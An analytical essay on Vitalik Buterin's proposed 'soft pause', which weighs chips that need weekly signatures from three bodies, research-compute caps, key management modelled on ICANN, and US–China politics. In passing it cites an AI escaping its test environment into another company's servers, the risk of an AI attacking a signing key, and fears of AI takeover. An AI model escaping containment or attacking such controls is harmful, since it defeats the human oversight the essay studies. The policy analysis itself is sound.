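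That premise also limits the soft pause. The better algorithms are at replacing chips, the less time a cut in chips buys. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 90% cut holds the laboratories below their starting point for about two years, which is as long as Buterin wanted the pause to last. After that, they would pass their starting point with the chips they had left. His premise therefore matters little for a pause of one or two years, but a longer one would need ever deeper cuts.

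Estimates of past algorithmic progress come from a period when researchers' supply of chips was growing quickly, so they may not hold during a soft pause. If that progress depends on large experiments, freezing the data centres would slow it too, and the work might take six years instead of four. A slower build-out would then have greater downsides than Buterin thinks, but a soft pause would also gain more time.

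### Capping research and leaving the rest running

A pause could also limit what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published for the AI Futures Project in November, proposes a cap on the share of its compute that an AI company may use to make AI more capable. In its example, a company uses 66% of its compute this way, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Another 19% serves customers. Under a 20% cap, the company could raise the customers' share to 51% and almost triple the compute it uses on safety research and on monitoring for misuse.

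The AI Futures Project estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. For the company in its example, that means cutting research compute by a factor of about 4.4, a much smaller cut than Buterin's. The estimate also depends on how soon the group expects AI to automate its own research. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of full automation in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and describes the group as more confident. If automation is further away, the same cap would start earlier relative to the explosion, and its effect could be quite different.

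The cap works only if companies report their compute honestly. Each company would log every job, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. A company might label capabilities research as safety work or run it on undeclared rented chips. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute goes uncounted, a 15% cap would really be 21%, and the cut in the example would be 3.1-fold instead of 4.4-fold.

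The proposal's great advantage is that it would stop much less computing than a soft pause, which would switch off 90% of everyone's compute. Suppose the leading laboratories use 40% of the world's AI compute and devote two-thirds of it to capabilities research, or about 27% of the total. Cutting that research tenfold would free about 24% of the world's AI compute for other work.

A soft pause that cut compute by 90% might slow the laboratories less than tenfold, because they could outbid hospitals and retailers for the chips that still ran. If they bought all the remaining compute and spent it on research, their research compute would fall only 2.6-fold, from 26% of the old world total to 10%. After a 99% cut, it would fall 26-fold even if they did the same. If the signing bodies chose the 90% cut, they would probably need a research cap too.

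The soft pause is in one respect much harder to game than a required slowdown, because nobody has to judge whether an experiment is safety research. The two measures could work in sequence, with the slowdown first. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, while Buterin's switch would need new chips to be produced for years beforehand.

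The AI Futures Project does not think a year is enough. Larsen and Dean call it "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Buterin's claim about "wartime mode" is an answer to this, but he gave no evidence that safety research can speed up by close to a hundredfold.

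### What everyone else would lose

Most hospital records, bank payments and websites run on ordinary processors, which a soft pause would not affect. The pause would stop services that run on data-centre AI chips, such as software that reads scans, transcribes consultations, detects fraud or writes code. Hospitals around the world that had come to rely on AI to read scans would all have to find radiologists at the same time and at short notice.

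The cut would do less harm if owners could choose what to run on the remaining 1–10% of compute. A cloud company could shut down its video generators and keep serving a hospital. If compute became scarce and expensive, the most valuable uses would tend to survive, but so would those of the richest buyers.

There seems to be no good estimate of the benefits lost in a pause. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, wrote on 1 September that he had seen no great analysis of what the world would lose if companies stopped or slowed frontier training. He was asking about a milder pause, in which people could keep using and adapting existing models. Buterin's pause would also take away most of those models.

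A cut this large would leave expensive hardware idle. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $625 billion. If chips last five years, leaving 90% of them idle wastes around $110 billion a year. Newer chips provide more compute for the money, so this estimate is too high in that respect, but it leaves out the buildings and the chips bought since 2025. It also leaves out the value of the services the chips would have provided, which should exceed the cost of the chips if customers are getting their money's worth.

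A soft pause would also hold back progress. IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI, and warns against slowing down lightly. Buterin agrees that the harm from delaying technology is "hard to overstate". His November argument that science would barely slow does not easily apply to a soft pause, because biologists would lose most of their AI tools overnight, whereas under a data-centre moratorium they would keep the ones they already have.

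This damage is small next to a catastrophe that kills millions, if the pause prevents one. It is much harder to justify after a false alarm, and the bodies that decide whether to pause would know this, so they might be more willing to use a less damaging measure. The June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* rejects six-month training pauses and data-centre moratoriums as unattractive on their own. It recommends a hard cap on research compute, a rising tax on research below the cap and a limit on single training runs.

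### When the chips come back on

A pause also lets chips or better algorithms build up, which would speed progress once it ended. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's favoured treaty, under which the United States and China would pause software progress but keep building data centres. The extra chips could make AI safer while the treaty lasted, but they would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the treaty broke down. A soft pause would instead restrict chips while researchers kept improving algorithms. If companies also kept building data centres, chips and better algorithms would both accumulate.

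If a two-year pause left 10% of the original compute running while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be 6.25 times as many chips at the end as at the start. Switching them all on would increase the available compute 62-fold. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, each chip would be nine times as productive. In the time it took to train a new model, the laboratories could be almost where they would have been without a pause.

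Companies would probably build much less than this, because few investors would pay for chips that may not run. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives other reasons to expect a slower rebound. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, so a company that skipped two generations would make more mistakes. A pause would also reduce both the research speedup from AI tools and the AI revenue that pays for more research. However, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* treats unused software improvements as the largest reserve of sudden progress and the one companies would use up fastest.

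Buterin did not say how the pause would end. AI Impacts suggests raising a ceiling gradually instead of removing it, and the signing bodies could do this if their weekly message contained a speed limit. Doubling the limit every three months would take chips from 10% of full speed to 100% in about ten months, or from 1% to 100% in about 20.

The signing bodies would also need to adjust the limit during the pause. If every new chip may run at 10% of full speed, a company can get more compute by buying more chips. With the stock of chips growing 2.5 times a year, total compute would return to its original level after two and a half years. To hold it at 10% of that level for two years, the signing bodies would have to lower the limit from 10% to 1.6%. Slower construction, which Buterin now favours, would reduce both the rebound and the need to lower the limit. It would also delay the switch to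 the new chips, because old ones would be replaced more slowly.

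## Who would hold the signatures, and how they could fail

Whoever signs the weekly message decides whether the world's large AI data centres run. Buterin wrote only that the signatures should come from three "major international bodies, including at least one non-military-affiliated". He named no candidates and gave no rule for ending a pause. His wording would allow two of the three bodies to have military ties.

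The chips would stop if any one of the three signatures were missing, and would restart only when all three were present. On the first day without a signature, nobody outside the body that did not sign would know whether it had called a pause or had a power cut.

Engineers who design such controls mostly leave others to decide who signs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists an institution among an agreement's requirements but covers only the technical mechanisms. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, and adds that chips could one day require the consent of several independent entities.

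### Requiring three signatures or two

Suppose each body independently misses a given week by accident with probability p = 0.1%. All three sign that week with probability (1 − p)³, or about 99.7%. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one accidental stop is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. If any two signatures were enough, the chips would stop only when at least two bodies missed the same week. The chance of that is about 3p², or three in a million, each week and about 0.02% over a year.

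However, a pause could then begin only if two bodies refused to sign. The table assumes that each body has a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency and refusing to sign, independently of the others.

| Signatures the chips need | Chance of an accidental stop in a year | Bodies that must refuse to start a pause | Chance of a pause in a real emergency | Keys a thief needs to break a pause that all three support |
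|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 14% | One | 94% | Three |
| Two of three | 0.02% | Two | 65% | Two |
| One of three | Almost zero | Three | 22% | One |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the FlexHEG design, suggests a version of the last row for licences that each name one chip. Any one of several major states could renew a licence, so they would all have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. That protects owners from a hostile government, but it makes an emergency pause unlikely.

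These results depend heavily on the assumed error rate. If each body failed to sign in 1% of weeks, three-of-three would stop the chips by accident in 79% of years and two-of-three in 1.5%. The bodies' mistakes may also have a common cause, such as a fault in software they all use. If there were a 0.05% chance each week of a fault that kept all three from signing, two-of-three would fail in about 2.6% of years, more than a hundred times as often as in the table.

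An accidental stop would end as soon as the late signature arrived, so it might last only hours. A grace period could prevent most of these stops. If chips kept running for one extra week without a valid message, the 14% would fall to about 0.05%, provided that a miss one week didn't make a miss the next more likely. But a deliberate pause could then take up to 14 days to begin instead of seven.

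The bodies could avoid most of that delay by also signing refusals. Chips would stop immediately if they received a refusal, and after the grace week if they received nothing, so an owner who blocked the refusal by unplugging a cable would gain only that week. A signed refusal would also show the public that the pause was deliberate. But a thief who copied one body's key could forge a refusal and stop the world's AI chips immediately. In Buterin's version, the thief could not stop them as long as the real body kept signing.

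### How the internet looks after a similar key

The closest working example is the root key of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Many computers check the directory's entries through a chain of signatures that ends at this single key. ICANN, an American non-profit organisation, manages the key through a function called IANA. If the signatures lapsed, computers that check them would reject the directory's answers, and many people could not reach websites.

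ICANN avoids this by signing early. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and volunteers usually meet four times a year to sign three months of working keys. The July 2025 ceremony covered the quarter that began in October, which left 11 weeks to try again if it failed. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days, and when Covid made travel difficult, ICANN signed enough keys for nine months. Neither problem interrupted the internet. The bodies in Buterin's proposal could also sign a quarter ahead, but a pause might then take months to begin.

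By July 2025 ICANN had held 58 of these ceremonies without letting the signatures lapse. That is a good record, but 58 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 5%. A body would need about 3,000 perfect weeks, or more than half a century, to show with similar confidence that it missed no more than one week in a thousand.

ICANN also protects the key from its own staff. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the volunteers, describes devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names the volunteers, who come from many countries and sometimes serve for over a decade. Each of the two American sites has seven volunteer officers, and at least three must attend to unlock the key. If each officer had an independent 10% chance of missing a ceremony, the chance of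 fewer than three attending would be less than 0.02%. External auditors also attend, according to CircleID (2023), and IANA publishes scripts, photographs and audit logs.

Each of Buterin's bodies could divide its key among several officials in the same way. The number of officials required to sign would affect how easily the body could pause AI. If any three of seven could sign, five would have to refuse to block the signature, but if five had to sign, three could block it. A weekly ceremony would also be 13 times as frequent as ICANN's, so the bodies would be tempted to automate it, which would bring the key closer to a network that an AI could attack.

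Changing a key is slow even when nobody opposes it. In 2017, ICANN postponed its first replacement of the root key by a year because it found that too many systems were unready. ICANN (2026) planned the current replacement to run from 2024 to 2027, with the old and new keys both valid for a long period. It began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the switch went to plan but that ICANN was assessing reports of affected systems. In the spring of 2025, about 90% of the computers that check the key had accepted the new one, according to a Verisign study that LACNIC cites. If 10% of AI chips missed a new key, those chips would stop when the old one expired.

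Losing a key would be worse than missing a weekly signature, because the body could not sign late. If each of the three bodies had a 0.1% chance of losing its key in any year, the chance of at least one losing its key within ten years would be about 3%. Backups reduce this risk but give thieves more places to steal the key from. With hash-based signatures, two backups must also never use the same one-time key.

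The bodies therefore need a rule for replacing a lost key. For example, the other two could jointly approve a new one after 90 days of silence. But the same rule would let them replace a body that was refusing on purpose, so no single body could keep a pause going for more than 90 days. Signed refusals would help here too, because a body that signs one shows that it still has its key. The others could then replace only a body that had signed nothing.

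### Bribes, threats and seizures

A week with 90% of the world's AI chips idle would waste about $2 billion, before counting the lost services. Someone who could make one body miss a week's signature could cause that loss and profit by betting against the shares of chip companies. Dividing each key among several officials would make bribery harder but would also slow honest decisions. Preventing a pause would be harder than causing one, because under three-of-three a company would have to bribe every body inclined to refuse.

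The companion paper on FlexHEG describes a more dangerous kind of sabotage. A state might secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign, seemingly out of caution, which would stop its rivals' chips while its own kept running. To prevent this, the paper proposes requiring all the approving states to agree to any change in the rules, but letting a smaller number extend the current permission if the full group could not agree on a new one.

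That safeguard also has drawbacks. If one state could extend the permission alone, it could do so secretly and keep running its own data centres under the old rules. If two out of three had to agree, two states could refuse unless the third met their demands. The paper suggests that states keep their keys in devices that number or date every message, so that no state can sign two conflicting messages.

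A government could also seize the key of a body based on its territory. Treaties usually protect the offices of international organisations from police searches, but a government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore them. A device could destroy its key during a raid to keep it from the government, but under three-of-three, losing the key would stop the chips. Each body would need backups or officials in several countries, which would make weekly signing slower and more expensive.

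Governments more often put pressure on the people in charge. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000. In 2002, while he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the organisation and accept inspections, the United States accused him of mismanagement and pushed for his removal. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

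The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has resisted such pressure better. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were fake, which undermined part of the American case for war. The United States later opposed giving him a third term, but the agency's board reappointed him in 2005.

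An honest finding can have violent consequences. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel had probably prepared the attack long before, but officials who expect their decisions to be used to justify an attack may hesitate to make them.

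ICANN's record of resisting government pressure is mixed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused because it wanted to stay neutral. Two years earlier, it had blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org addresses after California's attorney general urged it to. ICANN is a Californian corporation, so it had good reason to listen to him.

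Shared funding is a less obvious form of dependence. The United States is assessed for 22% of the UN's regular budget, a similar share of the OPCW's and about a quarter of the IAEA's. If all three signatories depended on one government's money, that government could pressure them all at once, and requiring two of three signatures would add little protection.

ICANN raises most of its money from fees on domain names. A similar $10 fee on each new H100-equivalent would raise about $300 million a year if the world added 30 million of them a year. That would pay for three well-run bodies. But most of the income would disappear if a pause stopped companies buying chips, so the bodies would have a reason not to call one. They could remove much of that incentive by saving two years' income beforehand.

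### Never starting a pause, or never ending one

The signatories might also agree, openly or tacitly, to sign every week whatever happened. Officials who stopped the world's AI over what looked like a false alarm would probably lose their jobs, even though nobody would know whether it had been false. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member request a surprise inspection of another member's territory, but none has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. The right to request one may still deter cheating, but its disuse suggests that governments are reluctant to use their strongest measures against one another.

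Adding signatories makes it more likely that at least one will refuse, but requiring all of seven bodies to sign raises the chance of an accidental stop from 14% to 31% a year. Choosing people with different loyalties is probably better than choosing more people. For instance, a body that includes doctors or climate scientists would have less to lose from a pause than one made up of trade officials.

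A pause could also outlast its purpose. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, including one to end a measure that the Council adopted without an end date. The Council imposed such sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, and the United States and Britain could keep most of them in force until May 2003, although France and Russia had wanted to ease them years earlier. Under three-of-three, each of Buterin's signatories could block the end of a pause in the same way.

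The Council later began putting end dates on many sanctions, which gave the advantage to whoever wanted them to end. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed. An automatic end date for a soft pause would have the same weakness. If chips could run without signatures after two years, a laboratory could wait for that date, and the signing bodies could not extend the pause even if the danger had grown.

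The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a cleverer rule. If a participant complained that Iran had broken the agreement, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not prevent the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025. Russia and China rejected the result, which weakened the sanctions because governments have to enforce them. Buterin's scheme would similarly stop the chips each week unless the signers approved, but the chips would enforce the outcome even if a government rejected it.

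A threshold that changes over time would suit a pause better than a fixed one. Chips could require all three signatures in normal times, any two after a month of pause, and any one after two years. A single body could then stop AI quickly, but it would have to persuade another within a month to keep the pause going, and a pause could last longer than two years only if all three wanted it to. Under the table's 60% assumption, a real emergency would lead to a pause 94% of the time and to one lasting more than a month 65% of the time. The chips would need a clock that their owners could not speed up.

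Some people might prefer the veto. The FlexHEG paper suggests that AI development could affect everyone so deeply that it should require the consent of all the major parties. It says this would be more practical if engineers can separate the chips that develop AI from those that serve hospitals and businesses. When permission expired, chips could fall back to a set of basic uses, which the paper compares to a bill of rights and which would include small computations of any kind. Buterin's scheme has no such fallback for a hospital that relies on a data centre.

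### What should trigger a pause

Buterin would start a pause after "warning signs" of catastrophe, so the signatories would have to decide which signs were serious enough. Suppose a catastrophe will follow a warning sign with probability P unless they act, and a pause would prevent it with probability s. If the catastrophe would do harm L and the pause would do harm C, pausing is worthwhile when P × s × L > C.

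Suppose a pause costs $1 trillion and has a 50% chance of preventing a $100 trillion catastrophe. It is worth calling if P is above 2%. If the catastrophe would cost only $10 trillion, P must be above 20%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a kind of AI that nobody has seen before.

The number of signatures required determines which body's estimate decides whether the chips keep running. Suppose the three bodies put P at 0.5%, 1% and 4%, and a pause is worthwhile above 2%. Under three-of-three, the most worried body stops the chips. Under two-of-three, the middle estimate decides, and the chips keep running. The most worried of several careful judges is more likely than the others to have overestimated the risk, a problem that Nick Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse. This is a reason to prefer two-of-three, unless a missed catastrophe would be so much worse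 than a false alarm that the bodies should accept many false alarms.

Other proposals try to avoid this judgement by measuring something simpler. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit the compute used in a training run, because tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Officials would still use tests to adjust the limit, lowering it when a new model matched an older one with less compute. A compute limit works for a ban on large training runs, but signatories could not use it to detect when an existing AI has started to misbehave.

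Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would require owners to switch off AI hardware if inspectors could no longer confirm that its use was permitted. Nobody would have to prove that an AI is dangerous, and owners would have a reason to cooperate with inspectors. However, the rule might shut down harmless data centres whenever a new technology defeated the inspectors' methods.

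Any rule that relies on incidents needs prompt reports of them. If the Australian Medicare breach had been the warning sign, the signatories would have approved 12 more weeks of AI development before hearing of it. Faster reporting would save far more time than switching to daily signatures.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to write the rule in advance. It met a sensible-sounding trigger, "an AI escapes its test environment and enters another company's servers", but few people would have wanted to switch off 90% of the world's AI chips in response. Requiring serious damage as well would avoid that, but the pause might then come too late. The best compromise is probably a list of incidents that oblige the bodies to meet within a day and publish their reasons, but not to pause.

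### Who gets a seat

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is one of the most detailed designs for an institution. It would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, that could later admit other members. Below the Council, a technical body with its own director-general would track chips and monitor training. The director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and could be recalled by the Council. Council members would fund the regular budget.

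New decisions by the Council would need both countries' agreement, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The director-general could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. In Buterin's scheme, by contrast, a pause would continue until everyone agreed to end it. A government that feared losing the AI race would much prefer the 30-day rule, but that rule would protect the world only if both countries recognised the danger within a month.

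The draft describes its Council as following the example of the IAEA's board, but the comparison is loose because that board has 35 members and none has a veto. The Council would also approve surprise inspections, so under the consensus rule the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it. The United States or China could also block the Council's budget, but both would keep gathering their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely on the technical body alone.

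A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty of this kind, cites the agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on the ozone layer as evidence that countries have done similar things before. He also warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be routine, and the history of those agreements supports his caution.

Scher and colleagues would begin with two countries because both are essential to any agreement and a small council can act quickly. Other states could join debates at the Council's invitation but could not vote. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less, in their view, than the present course. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the states that make the most advanced chips. Those states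 could require that several parties jointly control the chips, which the paper compares to distributing a veto. Buyers elsewhere would have to accept the controls or do without the chips.

Buterin wanted to avoid "draconian measures on small countries against their will". His exemption for consumer machines helps, but a hospital in Nairobi could still lose the AI service that reads its scans because of a decision made in Vienna or New York. Kenya's government might accept that decision if it had helped write the rules, and if the signatories published their evidence and faced a fixed deadline for renewing the pause. The government would have less reason to accept a pause imposed by two superpowers that had caused most of the danger.

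The FlexHEG paper suggests that smaller states could share one approver's role and decide together how to use it. Giving them a fourth signature would raise the yearly chance of an accidental stop from 14% to 19% if all four had to sign. They could instead hold the signature that Buterin reserves for a body without military ties. They would probably use it to bargain for access to AI as well as for safety, and the paper notes that some people would welcome that. Threatening to stop every AI chip would be a dangerous way to negotiate over technology, even if the demand were fair. Letting any two signers restart the chips after a month would limit the harm from such a threat and still give the smaller states a real vote.

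## Whether governments and companies would join

The compute pause would work only on chips that check for the signatories' signatures, so governments would first have to require chipmakers to build in that check. According to Coinlive, a critic who called Buterin's pause naive in January 2025 thought even a moderate slowdown was unlikely. Buterin replied that hardware would enforce the pause and that anyone who cheated would need months to make new chips. This assumes that governments agree to the pause before the danger begins.

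### Agreeing before the crisis

Under an ordinary treaty, each government would have to shut down its own data centres during a crisis and trust its rivals to do the same. If the chips already need signatures to keep running, no government has to order a shutdown. Governments also give up little by agreeing beforehand, because the chips run as usual until a pause.

Governments can foresee that installing the pause hardware would make a later shutdown possible. A defence minister who expects AI to decide the next war will therefore refuse to install it for the same reason she would refuse to shut down. Somebody would still have to persuade or force an unwilling state to install it, and Buterin proposes only the "hard work" of cooperating.

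A delay of months may also be too short. Suppose a country can make 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and needs six months to return to an old chip design without the part. By the end of a two-year pause, it would have made 750,000. If governments had cut the world's 20 million H100-equivalents by 90%, 2 million would be left, which is still more than the country had made. After a 99% cut, only 200,000 would be left, and the country would have almost four times as much compute as everyone else together. Countries would therefore be more tempted to break a deeper pause, and a cut near 99% would probably need inspectors in the chip factories.

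### What each party would gain and lose

The United States has the most compute to give up. Five American companies held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, against roughly 2 million in China. If both countries cut by 90%, America would have 1.4 million to China's 200,000, keeping its sevenfold lead. If only America cut, China would have more, with 2 million to America's 1.4 million. An American president is unlikely to accept that, so the two countries have to join together.

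A country's lead in chips can differ from its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Chinese researchers could also narrow the gap during a joint pause, because Buterin would not restrict research into better algorithms.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped with the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, argues that China would benefit from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. But a 90% cut for everyone would preserve America's advantage in chips rather than create a tie. China would probably want both countries to have the same number of chips, while America would want equal percentage cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, America and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan resented its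 smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

The worst outcome for chipmakers is a rule that binds only some of them. If Nvidia's chips could be stopped and Huawei's could not, a buyer in Brazil would have a good reason to choose Huawei. A rule that covered every chipmaker would remove that disadvantage. Nvidia also has less to lose in China than it once did. Eastland reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

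American companies can resist rules they dislike but do not always win. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a chip-export measure from the annual defence bill. A year later congressional leaders agreed to attach three such measures, including the Chip Security Act.

Cloud companies would own most of the idle machines. Buterin thinks that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm, but this depends on how likely investors think a pause is. If they put the chance at 1% a year, a company facing a two-year, 90% cut should expect to lose 1.8% of a year's computing each year. If they put it at 10%, the expected loss is 18%, and banks would lend much less for new data centres. The harm would grow as AI became more alarming, even if no pause ever happened.

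AI laboratories have the most to gain from a rule that applies to all of them. Scher and colleagues describe the laboratories' leaders as stuck in a collective action problem, and note that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Supporting a slower pace commits a company to much less than accepting a switch that could cut off most of its income for two years.

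Countries with few chips have little hardware to lose, but they would lose services that run abroad. The AI Futures Project would offer them data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Buterin's scheme offers them only protection from the catastrophe, so governments that doubt the danger would need some other reason to join.

### Equal limits or a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks limits on AI between equally matched rivals would not last. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that a few months of secret work could decide the race, so each side would always be tempted to break the limits. He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories and build a comfortable lead. It could use part of that lead to make AI safe, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting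 limits.

Buterin describes the last step more harshly, as forcing China to sign a protocol on how many machines it may run. He fears this approach would combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation, because both sides would hurry until one won, and the winner would then have power over everyone else. If governments have to limit people, he would rather they "limit everyone on an equal footing".

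Aschenbrenner's plan needs very little trust, since America would negotiate only after it had won, but it does need a long lead. If China is six months behind and America spends four months on safety, America has two months left, and China, knowing it is about to lose, has a strong motive to steal or sabotage the work. Buterin's approach needs far more trust at the start, but it does not depend on which side is ahead.

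The choice between racing and pausing depends largely on whether the winner could control the AI it built. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made this point to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to explode on it by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions its AIs would more likely than not turn on it. A president who believes him will see little to gain from winning, while one who thinks the laboratories can control their systems will see a joint pause as giving up a victory.

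### Whether armies could escape

Buterin expects governments to exempt their armies from any safety law. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a pause were a legal order to shut down, officials could add a similar exemption on the day they issued it. They could not do this under Buterin's scheme, because all the chips would need the same public message to keep running.

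A state could still order chips without the part the law requires, either by writing an exemption into the law or by ignoring it in secret. An army could also stockpile older chips before the rule took effect. The technical limit therefore does not prevent a military exemption, but it forces governments to arrange one years earlier.

Officials who panic in a crisis could not exempt a favoured programme from the pause, and an exemption planned in advance would involve a chip designer, a factory and many engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so Scott Alexander thinks controlling new supply would be easy if America and China both sent auditors.

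The auditors would need to count very carefully. A silicon wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so an army that wanted 50,000 chips would need about 1,000 wafers after allowing for faults. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, processes well over 100,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines, so the army's order would be less than 1% of one month's output. American officials would probably worry about cheating more than Chinese officials, because an American order placed in Taiwan would pass through foreign hands, whereas a Chinese order could stay inside China.

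Governments have recently accepted a rule about military AI, but it does not limit how much compute an army can buy. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on 19 November 2026 to keep people involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

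### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China has already objected to a suspected foreign off switch in AI chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with American export rules. The American government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

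Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 has one. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published his statement against kill switches, responding to both the lawmakers in Washington and the regulator in Beijing. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. Fear of a hidden switch was probably only part of the reason, because they also wanted those companies to buy from Huawei.

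Buterin's design would ease some of this fear, since nobody could use the weekly message to stop only Chinese chips. But Chinese officials would still have to believe that Nvidia's chips contained no other off switch, and that America was not hiding chips that could run without the message. To check for other switches, they would have to take sample chips apart and examine the circuits under a microscope. American officials would need to do the same with Huawei's chips.

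Nvidia has since begun requiring tracking from some cloud companies outside the United States, but it has made no similar concession on switching chips off. If America alone ordered Nvidia to include an off switch in exported chips, China would probably treat the order as proof of the 2025 accusation.

### Two larger agreements

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. *AI 2040* recommends it through a story in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Laboratories would publish their research methods, and both countries would raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. Each government would regulate its own companies.

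The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. The inspection equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping a new data centre would add 0.1% to 1% to its cost.

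Plan A also has off switches, but they would let each country disable the chips that the other had added since signing if the deal collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an alternative in which America builds data centres in Mongolia and China builds them in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Either version would need much more trust than Buterin's switch, which stops everyone at once.

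Critics doubt that this threat would hold the deal together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two sides have no procedure for settling a dispute before they start destroying each other's most valuable investments, and asks whether they would face a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspectors can detect violations but cannot give a country a reason to keep complying as leaders and relative power change. His objection also applies to Buterin's proposal, since a government can withdraw and order ordinary chips.

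The project's own writers put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists the objections that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either, and replies that anyone who believes them should start working on an alternative. He doesn't endorse the plan.

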